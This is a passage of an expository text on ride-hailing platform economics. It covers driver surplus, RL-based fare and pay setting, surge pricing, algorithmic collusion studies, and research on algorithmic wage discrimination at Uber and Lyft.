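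Between 2014 and 2017, Uber drivers' utilization in the 36 cities rose substantially, while fares fell and hourly earnings showed no clear trend. Hall and colleagues describe several of Uber's technical changes, such as assigning the next rider before the current trip ends, as attempts to keep drivers busier. Fare cuts also raise utilization, so the data cannot show how much of the increase came from each.

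### Measuring what drivers gain from flexible hours

Hourly earnings leave out much of what drivers value about the work. The cost subtracted in a driver's surplus includes whatever else she could have done with the time. Chen and colleagues inferred this from drivers' choices. If someone works an hour that should pay $15 and stays at home for one that should pay $25, her time was probably worth more in the second. The lowest hourly earnings for which she would work are her reservation wage, $h^*$. In the model it has a regular weekly pattern plus surprises that affect a whole week, a day or a single hour. The expected surplus from an hour is

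$S = \Pr(h^* < h) \times \left(h - E[h^* \mid h^* < h]\right)$

which is the chance that she works multiplied by her average gain when she does.

Suppose an hour of driving pays £20. The driver's time is worth £10 on a third of days, £16 on another third, and £30 on the rest, perhaps because a child is ill. If she can decide on the day, she works on the first two kinds of day and gains £10 or £4, an average of £4.67 over all days. If she has to commit in advance, her time is worth £18.67 on average, so her average gain falls to £1.33.

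Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 197,517 drivers in 20 US cities, using records from September 2015 to April 2016. Surplus came to about 40% of pay. The median driver's surplus was $154 a week, which would fall to $49 if she could not respond to unexpected changes from hour to hour, and to $19 if she had to work eight-hour shifts like a taxi driver's. Even drivers who worked more than 37 hours a week would have kept only about a quarter of their surplus under taxi-style shifts.

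A pay experiment in Orange County, California, gives the model some support. Uber offered a randomly chosen group of drivers a 10% pay rise for three weeks, but limits on which trips qualified cut the actual rise to about 2.3%. The model predicted these drivers' hours about as well as those of drivers who weren't offered the rise.

The surplus figures probably still overstate how much drivers gain from the arrangement. The alternatives used for comparison are stricter than many ordinary jobs, where an employee can usually call in sick. The sample contains only people who drove in at least 16 of 36 weeks, so it leaves out anyone who tried the work and soon gave up. An hour counts as work only if the driver spent at least ten minutes driving to a rider or carrying one, so someone who waited the whole hour for a request that never came is counted as having taken the hour off. One of the researchers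 worked for Uber at the time, and another was a former employee with stock options.

The method also assumes that drivers judge their earnings and costs correctly. A driver who forgets about depreciation will appear to gain from hours in which she loses money. Fisher (2024), in *Worker Welfare in the Gig Economy*, allows for such mistakes among food-delivery workers in Britain and still finds an average surplus of £1,000 a month. The mistakes make the surplus a fifth smaller than it could be.

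### Open entry and the risk of a quiet evening

These estimates are the best argument for leaving entry open. Many drivers work for a few hours around another job, study or caring for someone, and the app is most valuable to them when an unexpected bill arrives. A limit on driver numbers would protect existing drivers' earnings by shutting such people out. This happened in New York City after it introduced minimum pay for delivery workers. Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology industry group, reports that platforms capped the number of couriers who could be active at once. It acknowledges that the remaining couriers earned more, and more predictably.

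Open entry also leaves drivers with most of the risk of low demand. If orders in the earlier example fall by 20% one evening, the platform's pay bill also falls by 20%. The 1,000 drivers already working make £16 an hour instead of £20, while the cost of owning their cars stays the same. They can go home, but a driver who needs the money for rent may have to work longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that letting anyone drive at any time makes earnings uncertain and sometimes very low.

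People outside the market are harmed too. *High Emissions and Low Pay* (Slee, 2023) estimates that cutting riders' waits in Toronto by one minute adds 1,600 vehicles to the roads.

A large average surplus for drivers is not enough to determine whether unpaid waiting is a fair way to share the risk. Most of that surplus comes from being able to choose when to work, and a platform could preserve that choice while paying something for waiting. But it would then have a reason to limit how many drivers wait, which would probably reduce their flexibility. The main dispute is over how much flexibility they would lose.

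### Putting waiting time into the reward

Uber's and Lyft's systems give zero reward for idling, so waiting affects their estimates only by delaying the next trip. In the first section's example, a driver waited 50 minutes in a suburb, and the estimate for that suburb fell from £70 to £69. If the program subtracted £6 for each hour of waiting, the reward for those 50 minutes would be −£5 and the estimate would fall to £68.50. The policy would learn to avoid the suburb sooner and more strongly.

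For a whole fleet, let $G$ be the existing reward, $H$ the total hours drivers spend online, $B$ the hours they spend on trips, and $\kappa$ the charge for an hour of waiting. The new reward is

$R = G - \kappa(H - B) = G + \kappa B - \kappa H$

If the policy only dispatches drivers and the number online is fixed, its choices cannot change $\kappa H$. The charge then acts as a bonus for each hour a driver spends on a trip, so it keeps drivers busier but may also favour long trips over short ones.

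The effect is different when the policy can bring more drivers online. Suppose a message or bonus draws in 100 people for an hour, and quicker pickups lead to 30 more trips of 20 minutes, each worth £3 to the platform after pay and bonuses. A reward based on profit rises by £90. The new trips take up ten hours, so waiting increases by 90 hours. With $\kappa$ at £5 an hour, this waiting subtracts £450, and the reward falls by £360 instead. Adding the £300 that drivers earn from the new trips, at £10 each, would still leave a loss of £60. The other riders' shorter waits might be worth more than £60, and bringing in the extra drivers would then be worthwhile.

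The charge is hard to set because an hour of waiting is a small burden for someone who leaves the app on while doing errands or working for a rival platform, and a much larger one for someone circling the city centre for an order. Training also has to cover a period long enough for new drivers to join when earnings rise. If the simulator keeps the number of drivers fixed, the policy is not trained to account for the longer waits that better earnings this month will bring two months later.

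A well-chosen $\kappa$ changes the policy's decisions, but drivers receive money for waiting only if the platform pays them for that time or, as under New York City's utilization rule, has to pay more per trip to make up for it.

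## Setting fares to maximize profit

A policy that sets fares also affects which riders travel, unlike one that only dispatches drivers. The following example shows what such a policy would do if trained to maximize profit. Uber's and Lyft's real systems may work differently.

### Finding the most profitable fare

Suppose riders on one route value the trip at anything from $10 to $30, with every value equally likely, and each trip costs the platform $12, mostly in driver pay. The policy isn't given the range or any rider's value. It can quote $15, $18, $21, $24 or $27, and it starts by choosing among them at random.

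For each fare $p$ the policy keeps an estimate, $Q(p)$, of the profit from quoting it. If the rider accepts, the reward $r$ is $p - 12$. If she closes the app, it is zero. After each quote the policy corrects its estimate with the same kind of update as in dispatch, leaving out future rewards:

$Q(p) \leftarrow Q(p) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(p)\,]$

If the estimate for a $21 fare is $4.00 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an acceptance raises it to $4.50 and a refusal lowers it to $3.60. As the estimates settle, the policy quotes the fare with the highest estimate most of the time, but it still occasionally tries the others in case riders' behavior has changed.

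A rider accepts when the trip is worth at least $p$ to her, which has a probability of $(30-p)/20$. The estimates therefore move towards the average profit per potential rider:

$\Pi(p) = \dfrac{(p-12)(30-p)}{20}$

The slope of this curve is $(42-2p)/20$, which is zero at $21. At that fare, 45% of riders buy and profit averages $4.05 per quote, compared with $3.60 at either $18 or $24. A single acceptance or refusal gives little information about average profit, so the policy needs about 570 quotes at each fare before the 45-cent gap between $18 and $21 is twice its standard error. A large platform can collect that many quickly.

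Rider surplus, again averaged over all potential riders, is $(30-p)^2/40$. It is $2.03 at the profit-maximizing fare of $21 and $8.10 at a fare of $12, which just covers the cost. Of the roughly $6 that riders lose at the higher fare, the platform gains $4.05. The other $2.03 goes to nobody, because people who value a trip at more than $12 but less than $21 no longer take it.

*Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* reviews simulation studies that train fare policies on different rewards. Some use the provider's profit alone, one adds the share of orders that drivers respond to, and others take riders' and drivers' costs into account.

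### Fares for individual riders

If a platform could predict how much each rider values a trip, perhaps from past bookings, it could charge riders different fares. The table continues the example, with profit and surplus averaged over all potential riders.

| What the platform knows | Most profitable fares | Riders who travel | Profit | Rider surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $21 | 45% | $4.05 | $2.03 |
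| Whether a rider's value is above $20 | $16 or $21 | 65% | $4.85 | $2.43 |
| Whether a rider's value is above $25 | $18.50 or $25 | 57.5% | $5.36 | $1.68 |
| Each rider's exact value | That value, if at least $12 | 90% | $8.10 | $0 |

Dividing riders at $20 harms nobody, because the upper group still pays $21 and the lower group gets a cheaper fare. Dividing them at $25 makes a quarter of riders pay $4 more, and riders' average surplus falls even though more of them gain than lose. The $25 division is more profitable, so a policy trained to maximize profit would choose it. If the platform knows exactly what each rider would pay, everyone whose trip is worth its cost travels, but the platform takes the entire gain.

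A study of Liftago, a taxi app in Prague, found a similar mix of winners and losers. Drivers on Liftago bid for each request with a price and a pickup time, and the rider chooses among the bids. The economists used 1.9 million requests from 2016 to 2018 to estimate each rider's sensitivity to price and waiting, then simulated other ways of setting fares, as they explain in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*

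Replacing the auction with a single fare and driver payment for each trip, both set by the platform, nearly tripled the platform's profit. Rider surplus fell by about a third and drivers' profits by about 75%, and the share of requests that led to a trip dropped from 62.6% to 47.1%. Moving from that uniform fare to personal ones raised the platform's profit by about 8% and drivers' by 13%, and lowered rider surplus by 2% to 3%. About 62.5% of riders were better off with personal fares. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and fell by about half for the least sensitive.

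These results suggest that a platform's power to set fares and pay can matter more than whether it uses personal data. The size of the drivers' loss is less certain, because the model assumes that they stay on the platform after the cut. That is plausible for Liftago, which provides a small part of their income, but less so for a platform they depend on.

### Charging more when cars are scarce

Now suppose that there are only enough cars for 45% of potential riders, instead of one for everyone who wants a trip. At a fare of $12, 90% ask for a trip and half of them get one, regardless of how much they need it. The riders who travel value the trip at $21 on average, so the total surplus is $4.05 per potential rider. At a fare of $21, the cars go to the people who value the trip most, and the total rises by $2.03 to $6.08, whereas the same fare reduced the total by $2.03 when there were enough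 cars for everyone.

Riders as a group are still worse off at that moment, because their surplus falls from $4.05 to $2.03 and the platform takes the rest. Surge pricing benefits riders only if it also helps them in some other way, such as by shortening pickups or lowering fares at other times.

Surge pricing can shorten pickups considerably by preventing the wild goose chases described earlier. Suppose 100 drivers are working and each trip takes 20 minutes. With four-minute pickups, they complete 250 trips an hour. If high demand uses up the free cars and pickups take 20 minutes, they complete only 150. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2018), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, argue that longer pickups also lower drivers' earnings, so some drivers leave and the shortage gets worse. A higher fare reduces requests until there are free cars nearby again. The platform could also prevent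 the problem by charging a high fare all day, which Castillo and colleagues expect would probably happen if surge pricing were banned. Knoepfle was at Uber, which has an interest in the argument, but the mechanism does not depend on that interest. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* adds that some changes to the matching algorithm can also prevent wild goose chases.

An RL policy can take scarcity into account through the value function. If sending a car on this trip means giving up $m$ in expected profit from other trips, the most profitable fare in the example becomes

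$p^* = \dfrac{30 + 12 + m}{2}$

With $m$ at $6, the fare rises from $21 to $24. A fare that covered only the trip's cost and the forgone profit would be $18, so the remaining $6 is a markup. The rider sees only the total and cannot tell how much of it is due to the shortage.

### Who gained from surge pricing in Houston

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates these effects from Uber's records. The paper's 2020 draft describes about half a million trips in central Houston in March and April 2017, when Lyft had left the city and Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. The records included people who opened the app but did not book, so Castillo could estimate how riders respond to fares and pickup times. Castillo combined these estimates with a model of when and where drivers work, then simulated the same market under uniform pricing, where fares depend only on a trip's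 distance and duration but Uber still chooses their overall level.

Surge pricing raised total surplus by 2.15% of gross revenue compared with uniform pricing. Riders gained the equivalent of 3.57% of gross revenue, while drivers lost 0.98% and Uber lost 0.50% in current profits.

The draft explains why the two sides fared so differently. Quicker pickups save time for both, but riders, who are often hurrying to an airport or an appointment, value it more than drivers, whose time is worth only slightly more than the minimum wage in the model. Sending cars to the riders who want them most does little for drivers, who earn about as much from one passenger as from another. Surge pricing also lets Uber charge less on average, because a uniform fare has to be high all week to prevent wild goose chases on a Friday night.

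Riders at every income level gain, while drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. People who drive mainly at busy times benefit from the higher fares, but those who work all day also get the lower fares in quiet hours. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing’s Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* reports a similar pattern in two Chinese cities, where part-time drivers gained the most from surge pricing and full-time drivers the least, although surge pricing could raise drivers' total income.

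Riders' gains in Houston may not carry over to a policy trained on profit. In the draft, Castillo found that Uber's general level of fares in 2017 was about the best possible for riders and well below the level that would have maximized short-run profit. Castillo therefore assumes that without surge, Uber would pick the uniform fare best for riders. A company that set fares to maximize profit could use the same technique and keep more of the benefit.

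Riders' behaviour would make it easy to profit from higher fares. Castillo estimated that a 10% fare rise reduces trips by less than 10% even in the long run, and by far less in the short run. A policy that learned only from whether each rider accepts a fare would usually earn more by raising fares, but it would not account for riders who open the app less often in later months. *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation* reports an estimate that riders gained $1.60 in surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX, Uber's standard service, so such a policy could take a lot from riders.

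### Competing sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competition should limit the markup, because a platform that charges $21 for a trip that costs $12 invites a rival to charge $20. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested in simulations whether RL programs would undercut each other in this way. Two firms sold similar products, and each used Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from every action in every state. The state was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, each table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The update adds future profit to the one in the fare example:

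$Q(s,p) \leftarrow Q(s,p) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p') - Q(s,p)\,]$

Here $p'$ is a possible price in the next period. A program can therefore learn that undercutting brings in money now but leads to a state where both firms earn less.

The programs did not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance, but their profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 85% in the main version of the experiment, and fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

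Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and the two prices then climbed back together, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut lost money once later periods were included. Programs that could not remember past prices, or that gave little weight to future profit, priced close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned a scheme of reward and punishment, which is what economists mean by collusion. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, which the programs had not made.

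The programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle with mid-range settings. Uber's surge prices in Houston changed every two minutes, and at that pace 850,000 periods would take more than three years. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls real-time Q-learning in actual markets impractical for this reason, though it also reports that 27% of companies that sell repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. Calvano and colleagues argue that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first. But when they paired programs that had trained with different partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

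In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) accept the finding of high prices but dispute the explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in nearly the same simulated market, then switched off learning and examined what each pair would do in every state. Undercutting for one period was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the rival usually cut its price even when they forced a program to raise its own, which makes little sense as a punishment for undercutting. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every possible starting state, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

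Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-run plan against each program, allowing for plans that keep undercutting it. Following that plan would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs that, like Calvano and colleagues' programs, trained until their behaviour was stable. Prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found such a plan, not because the rival would have made it unprofitable.

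Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that under certain conditions Q-learning sellers can settle permanently on a high price because they never find out that undercutting would be more profitable. The same process can also trap them at the competitive price, depending on which prices they happen to try early on.

Customers pay the high price under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the high price depends on behavior that two programs learned together, replacing one of them could lower prices, at least for a while. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate runs with learning switched off, the gap between their prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%.

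None of these experiments tested Uber's or Lyft's software, and ride-hailing differs from the simulations in ways that probably make such habits harder to form. The simulated sellers always see each other's last price and never run out of stock, while ride-hailing platforms quote a separate fare for each trip and depend on how many drivers are free. Fares also vary by the cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with training time fixed, prices moved much closer to the competitive level when the programs could choose from 100 prices instead of 15. Calvano and colleagues still found a 70% profit gain with 100 prices, though they measured profits rather than prices and trained the programs differently. However, Uber and Lyft together hold about 95% of the American market, and two systems that compete with each other for years have more time to settle into a shared pattern than sellers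 whose competitors keep changing.

### What volunteers saw on Uber and Lyft

For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked fares on 15 Uber routes and 15 Lyft routes across 17 states in March and April 2026. They generally checked within six minutes of one another, and often within the same minute. Others took rides together in Portland.

Volunteers saw more than one price on each of the 30 routes, and the median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4%. On an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices, from less than $31 to about $65. Consumer Reports originally published a median gap of 49.8%. Uber then matched the anonymized data to its own records and pointed out mistakes by three volunteers, one of whom had looked up trips booked in advance, which usually cost more. Consumer Reports removed those prices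 and recalculated the gap.

Much of the spread came from discounts. Eighteen volunteers checked the same Uber route in Phoenix at 5:47 one evening and saw base fares between about $55 and $60, a gap of roughly 9%. Thirteen also received promotions, and final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, most base fares were either about $12.93 or $14.99, but after discounts one volunteer would have paid only $2.28. Both companies say they use personal data to target promotions but not to set base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this.

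Some of the discounts may not have been real. One Florida rider saw a fare of $82.08 crossed out and replaced with $65.95, while another saw $65.95 for the same route with no discount. By Consumer Reports' count, 12.4% of advertised discounts were of this kind. Uber replied that a crossed-out fare labelled "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past prices, and that its market has no true baseline fare. Keith Chen, a former head of economic research at Uber who helped create its surge algorithm, said that a baseline can be found in the data. If riders accepted more often when they saw crossed-out fares, a policy rewarded for bookings would learn to display them whether or not the saving was real.

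The companies also rejected the main comparison. Uber said its prices change "nearly every second", so two requests are never for quite the same trip. Lyft repeated Patil's point about many people checking one route at once. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, thought it unlikely that so few people could have such a large effect in a big city. But the test could not account for the number of nearby drivers, the accuracy of each phone's reported location, or network delays, which may explain some of the differences in base fares.

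Repeated checks with the same accounts would help distinguish personal targeting from market changes or random price experiments, which should make an account's fare higher on some routes and lower on others. If one account kept getting a higher base fare than the others at the same places and times, personal targeting would be more likely. Even that would not show that the platform uses RL, since a fixed formula could produce the same pattern. An auditor would have to see how the system changes its fares after riders accept or refuse them, and Wilson says that Uber and Lyft do not allow independent audits.

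## Learning the lowest pay a driver will accept

A platform can learn from drivers' responses to pay offers, as it can from riders' responses to fares. A driver's reservation pay is the lowest pay at which she would take a given trip. If she accepts $13, her reservation pay is at most $13, and if she refuses, it is higher. The platform can therefore use each offer to learn about her reservation pay as well as to fill the trip. As with fares, the examples here assume a policy trained to maximize profit.

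### The best offer for one driver

Suppose a rider pays $20 for a trip, and drivers' reservation pay for it lies anywhere from $6 to $16, with every value equally likely. An offer of $w$ has a $(w-6)/10$ chance of success, so the platform's average profit per request is

$\Pi(w) = \dfrac{(20-w)(w-6)}{10}$

The best single offer is $13. Drivers accept it 70% of the time, and per request it yields $4.90 for the platform and $2.45 in surplus for drivers. The table compares this with the outcomes when the platform knows more.

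| What the platform knows | Best offers | Trips that go ahead | Platform | Drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $13 | 70% | $4.90 | $2.45 | $7.35 |
| Whether reservation pay is above $11 | $11 or $15.50 | 95% | $6.53 | $2.26 | $8.79 |
| Each driver's exact reservation pay | That amount | 100% | $9.00 | $0 | $9.00 |

As with riders' fares, the total gain is largest when the platform knows each driver's reservation pay exactly, but the platform then keeps all of it. Partial knowledge also shifts money between drivers. Those whose reservation pay is below $11 lose $2 a trip, while many of the others get an offer worth accepting for the first time.

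The platform can get part of this knowledge from a driver's answer to one earlier offer. Suppose it has two identical trips for the same driver, and she accepts any offer that covers her reservation pay. If the platform offers $13 both times, it earns $9.80 in total on average. If it instead offers $12 first, then repeats $12 if she accepts or raises the offer to $16 if she refuses, it earns $11.20. Her average surplus over the two trips falls from $4.90 to $4.40. An RL policy could find this plan if its state included her past answers and its value function counted the later trip.

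Data on which jobs workers accept suggest that a platform could gain from knowing the lowest pay they will take. In *Worker Utility as Hysteresis*, Frydrych (2026) estimated acceptance thresholds from 36,891 jobs that workers took or refused on a Polish gig platform. Under the model's recommendations, about three-quarters of the jobs would pay less, by a median of 31%, because workers would very probably accept them anyway. Most of the rest would pay more, by a median of 7%. Frydrych predicted that these changes would cut the wage bill by 21.3% and raise the share of jobs filled by 9.7 percentage points. The predictions are based on past data rather than a trial. They may be too optimistic, because Frydrych also found that pay cuts reduce acceptance more than equal rises increase it, and argues that workers' thresholds depend on what they have been offered before.

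### Offering the trip to several drivers in turn

In the example so far, a refusal loses the trip. In practice the platform can try someone else, and Ma, Ma and Romero (2026), in *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms*, work out how this changes the best offer. To maximize profit, the platform should choose the pay $w$ that satisfies

$w + \dfrac{F(w)}{f(w)} = v - V$

Here $v$ is the fare, $F(w)$ is the chance that a driver accepts pay $w$, $f(w)$ is the rate at which that chance rises with pay, and $V$ is the profit the platform expects from the remaining drivers if this one refuses. In the example, $F(w)/f(w)$ is $w-6$, so the best offer is $(26-V)/2$.

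The calculation starts with the last driver. No driver comes after her, so $V$ is zero and the platform offers her $13, an offer worth $4.90 to the platform. With her in reserve, $V$ is $4.90 for the driver before her, and the platform offers that driver only $10.55.

| Drivers the platform can ask | First offer | Trips that go ahead | Platform | Drivers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $13.00 | 70% | $4.90 | $2.45 |
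| Two | $10.55 | 84% | $6.97 | $2.37 |
| Three | $9.51 | 89% | $8.21 | $2.15 |

Extra drivers fill more trips, but drivers' combined surplus falls and is split among more people. The platform knows nothing about any individual driver here. Two drivers with identical records can see different pay for the same trip only because one comes later in the queue.

If the platform asks the nearest driver first and raises its offer after each refusal, the nearest driver gets the lowest offer, and the job may go to someone farther away. In Ma and colleagues' illustration, the best-placed worker gets a $5 offer that every worker would refuse, and a worse-placed one then takes the job for $10. They prove that asking the best match first, which they call greedy ranking, still maximizes total surplus if the platform plans all its offers together and reservation pay follows one of several common distributions,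 including the uniform one used here. In the uniform case it also maximizes profit. For any distribution, greedy ranking with well-chosen offers achieves at least $n/(2n-1)$ of the surplus achievable if the platform knew all $n$ workers' reservation pay in advance, or two-thirds when there are two workers.

A platform can make a low first offer without taking advantage of drivers. With two drivers available, a platform that maximized total surplus would also start low, at $11, because the second driver might do the trip at a lower cost. But it would then offer the second driver at least $16, so that every trip went ahead. The profit-maximizing platform offers no more than $13, which leaves 16% of riders without a ride.

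### Why a driver might refuse a good offer

The two-trip plan works only if drivers answer honestly. A driver with reservation pay of $10 who accepts $12 twice gains $4. If she refuses the first offer, the second is $16 and she gains $6. Refusing costs her $12 - c$ now, where $c$ is her reservation pay, and brings her an extra $4 on the next trip. With $\gamma$ as her discount factor, she should refuse when

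$4\gamma > 12 - c$

A fully patient driver, with $\gamma$ at 1, refuses the first offer if her reservation pay is above $8. If all drivers reason this way, only 20% accept that offer, and the platform earns $6.40 over the two trips, compared with the $9.80 it would have earned by ignoring their answers. A driver who needs the money today might have a $\gamma$ of 0.25, in which case she refuses only if her reservation pay is above $11.

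Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proved a general version of this result for advertisers who repeatedly buy space on web pages. An advertiser refuses a price so that later prices will fall, just as a driver refuses an offer so that later pay will rise. If a buyer accepts only very low prices, an ordinary learning algorithm treats them as the most she will ever pay and charges her very little, and an algorithm that learns faster makes this mistake sooner.

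Amin and colleagues measured the seller's loss against what it would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. The loss depends on the buyer's horizon, $T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The horizon never exceeds 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but equals $T$ when $\gamma$ is 1. If the highest possible value of the good is 1, every seller algorithm loses at least $T_\gamma/12$ against some buyer. The loss against a fully patient buyer therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the seller cannot profit from what it learns.

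An impatient buyer is easier to learn from. One of Amin and colleagues' algorithms tests each price for a set number of rounds, then charges the best-performing one for a longer period, whatever the buyer does. The buyer can influence that price only by giving up good purchases throughout the test, which isn't worthwhile if the test is long enough. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) describes a later algorithm that brings the seller's loss close to the theoretical minimum, partly by deterring buyers from refusing prices they would be willing to pay.

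Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, applies similar reasoning to Uber in a model with two trips and two types of driver. Suppose the fare is $20 and the lowest pay a driver will accept is either $8 or $14. If drivers plan ahead, Uber gains from making a low test offer only when more than half of them are of the $8 type. If they think only about the current trip, the threshold is a third. Drivers who plan ahead earn more on average, because the test offer has to be high enough to stop the $8 drivers from pretending to be $14 drivers.

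Kala concludes that drivers can push back by refusing some good offers, but a driver acting alone may be unable to. She may need today's fare for rent or fuel, while the platform can wait. If she refuses, the trip goes to another driver, so she loses more than the platform does. Amin and colleagues assume that the buyer has studied the seller's algorithm, but a driver sees only her own offers and cannot tell whether refusing will bring her better pay or fewer trips.

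Refusing alone is also pointless if the platform learns from drivers as a group, because one driver's refusals barely change its estimate. She loses the pay from every offer she refuses, and any resulting increase is spread across all drivers. Drivers would have to refuse together to raise offers. Ma and colleagues mention widespread reports of workers who accept fewer than one offer in ten now that apps show the pay in advance, but much of this could be ordinary selectiveness rather than an attempt to raise future offers.

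### Dubal's argument

This debate takes its name from Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). The term refers to companies paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behavior, supply and demand. It includes decisions about who gets which trip, since these affect a driver's hourly earnings. The definition is therefore much wider than learning the lowest pay a driver will accept. It would cover the rising offers in the queue example, and might cover the dispatch rule that leaves one driver waiting outside a theatre.

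Dubal, a law professor, did several years of fieldwork among Uber and Lyft drivers in California. Many relied on surge pay and "quests", bonuses that might add $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Drivers reported that colleagues in the same area saw different surge amounts and that Uber did not offer everyone the same quests. Some claimed that ride requests slowed as drivers neared a quest's target.

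Dubal argues from this that personalized pay violates two legal and moral norms behind American wage law, a minimum rate for time worked and equal pay for equal work. Drivers judged their own pay by these standards even though nobody paid them by the hour. Under personalized pay, a driver cannot predict how much they will earn in an hour, and a colleague may earn more for the same work. The drivers who depended most on the apps often compared the work to gambling. The practice is often legal anyway, because most of these laws do not cover independent contractors. Dubal adds that hidden differences in pay set drivers against one another and make it harder for them to organize.

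Dubal argues that greater transparency would not be enough because the formulas keep changing. Drivers who found a reliable way to reach their income target were often devastated when the system changed and their method stopped working. Dubal instead proposes a ban that workers could not sign away. In one version, platforms could set pay using only distance, driving time, location and time of day, on top of a uniform floor for all hours worked. Dubal leaves open whether the ban should apply only to dominant companies and whether bonuses could continue if everyone received the same ones.

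Unpredictable and unequal pay would be a problem even if Uber had never estimated the lowest pay a driver would accept. The claim that companies may pay each driver only that much needs different evidence, because drivers rarely see one another's offers. WFDD (2023), an American radio station, reported that two brothers opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw slightly different pay for nearly identical jobs. Personal targeting could explain the difference, but so could a random price test or the brothers' places in a queue.

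### Uber's position on individual targeting

Uber used to pay American drivers fixed rates per mile and per minute. In 2022 it began replacing these in many places with upfront fares, which show the pay and the destination before a driver decides whether to take a trip. According to Uber's announcement for California, *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2022), pay no longer depends on fixed rates alone and may also depend on factors such as the time to the pickup and the destination, demand at the destination, and any surge.

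None of these factors is specific to the driver. Demand at the destination resembles the value function used in dispatch. Drivers will probably accept less for a trip that ends near the next request, so a platform could reduce pay on such trips without personal data. But the list may be incomplete. When a reporter for The Markup asked for every factor, Uber replied that fares reflected more than time and distance, but did not explain how the algorithm calculates them (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022). Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told the reporter that there was no evidence of individual targeting, but that Uber's secrecy made it impossible to check.

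Uber has denied the practice. In a December 2021 letter, which Dubal quotes, it called suggestions of pricing based on user profiling "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". The letter predates the new American pay system. Uber's promise not to personalize riders' fares does not cover driver pay.

### Two million trips around the 2022 pay change

Kala's study is the most direct test so far of whether pay depends on a driver's refusals. It uses records of 1.91 million trips by 647 American Uber drivers between January 2021 and June 2025, which the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group, collected from drivers. According to drivers, upfront fares arrived in six states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September, while 15 states in the sample kept fixed rates. Kala compared changes in pay between places that had switched to upfront fares and places that had not. The comparison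 controls for each trip's distance, duration, location and hour, and for lasting differences between drivers. It assumes that without the switch, pay in both groups would have moved in parallel, as it broadly had before.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the switch | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per trip, all drivers | −$0.76 | $0.63 |
| Base pay per trip, for a driver who refuses nothing | −$1.27 | $0.68 |
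| Difference in that effect for each extra 10 points in refusal rate | +$0.11 | $0.06 |
| Rider's fare per trip | −$2.88 | $1.09 |
| Wait between trips, for a driver who refuses nothing | −1.61 minutes | 0.72 minutes |

For the average driver in the sample, who refused 26% of offers, the estimated fall in base pay is about $1, or 6% of the average. The estimate is $0.69 with a method designed for policies that start at different times. The conclusion of Kala's preliminary draft gives $2.41, which does not match any of the main estimates. Pay per trip probably fell, but the 95% margins of error around both pay estimates in the table include zero.

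Hourly earnings probably changed less than pay per trip. At the sample's averages, losing $1 a trip and waiting 1.6 minutes less would reduce hourly earnings by about 1.5%, counting time on trips and the waits between them. Fares also fell by more than pay, which is some evidence against Uber having used the new system mainly to take money from drivers, though audits of its take rate are a better test.

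Kala found that a driver whose refusal rate was 10 percentage points lower lost about 11 cents more per trip, or $14 over a typical month of 130 trips. The draft marks this result as significant at the 1% level in one table and at the 10% level in another, and the standard error supports the 10% level. Pay for similar trips also became more unequal between drivers in places that switched, but not in the others.

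Kala interprets this pattern as a sign that Uber's algorithm learns the lowest pay each driver will accept. But the same reform also let drivers see the pay before accepting a trip, which could produce the pattern even if Uber did not tailor offers to individual drivers. Suppose Uber offers everyone $10, $12 or $14 for similar trips, at random. A driver who accepts everything averages $12 per trip, while one who refuses the $10 offers averages $13 on the trips she completes. Before the reform, drivers could not see the pay in advance, so they could not choose trips this way. Kala has data only on completed trips, so he cannot tell whether Uber made some drivers better offers or those drivers were choosier about similar offers.

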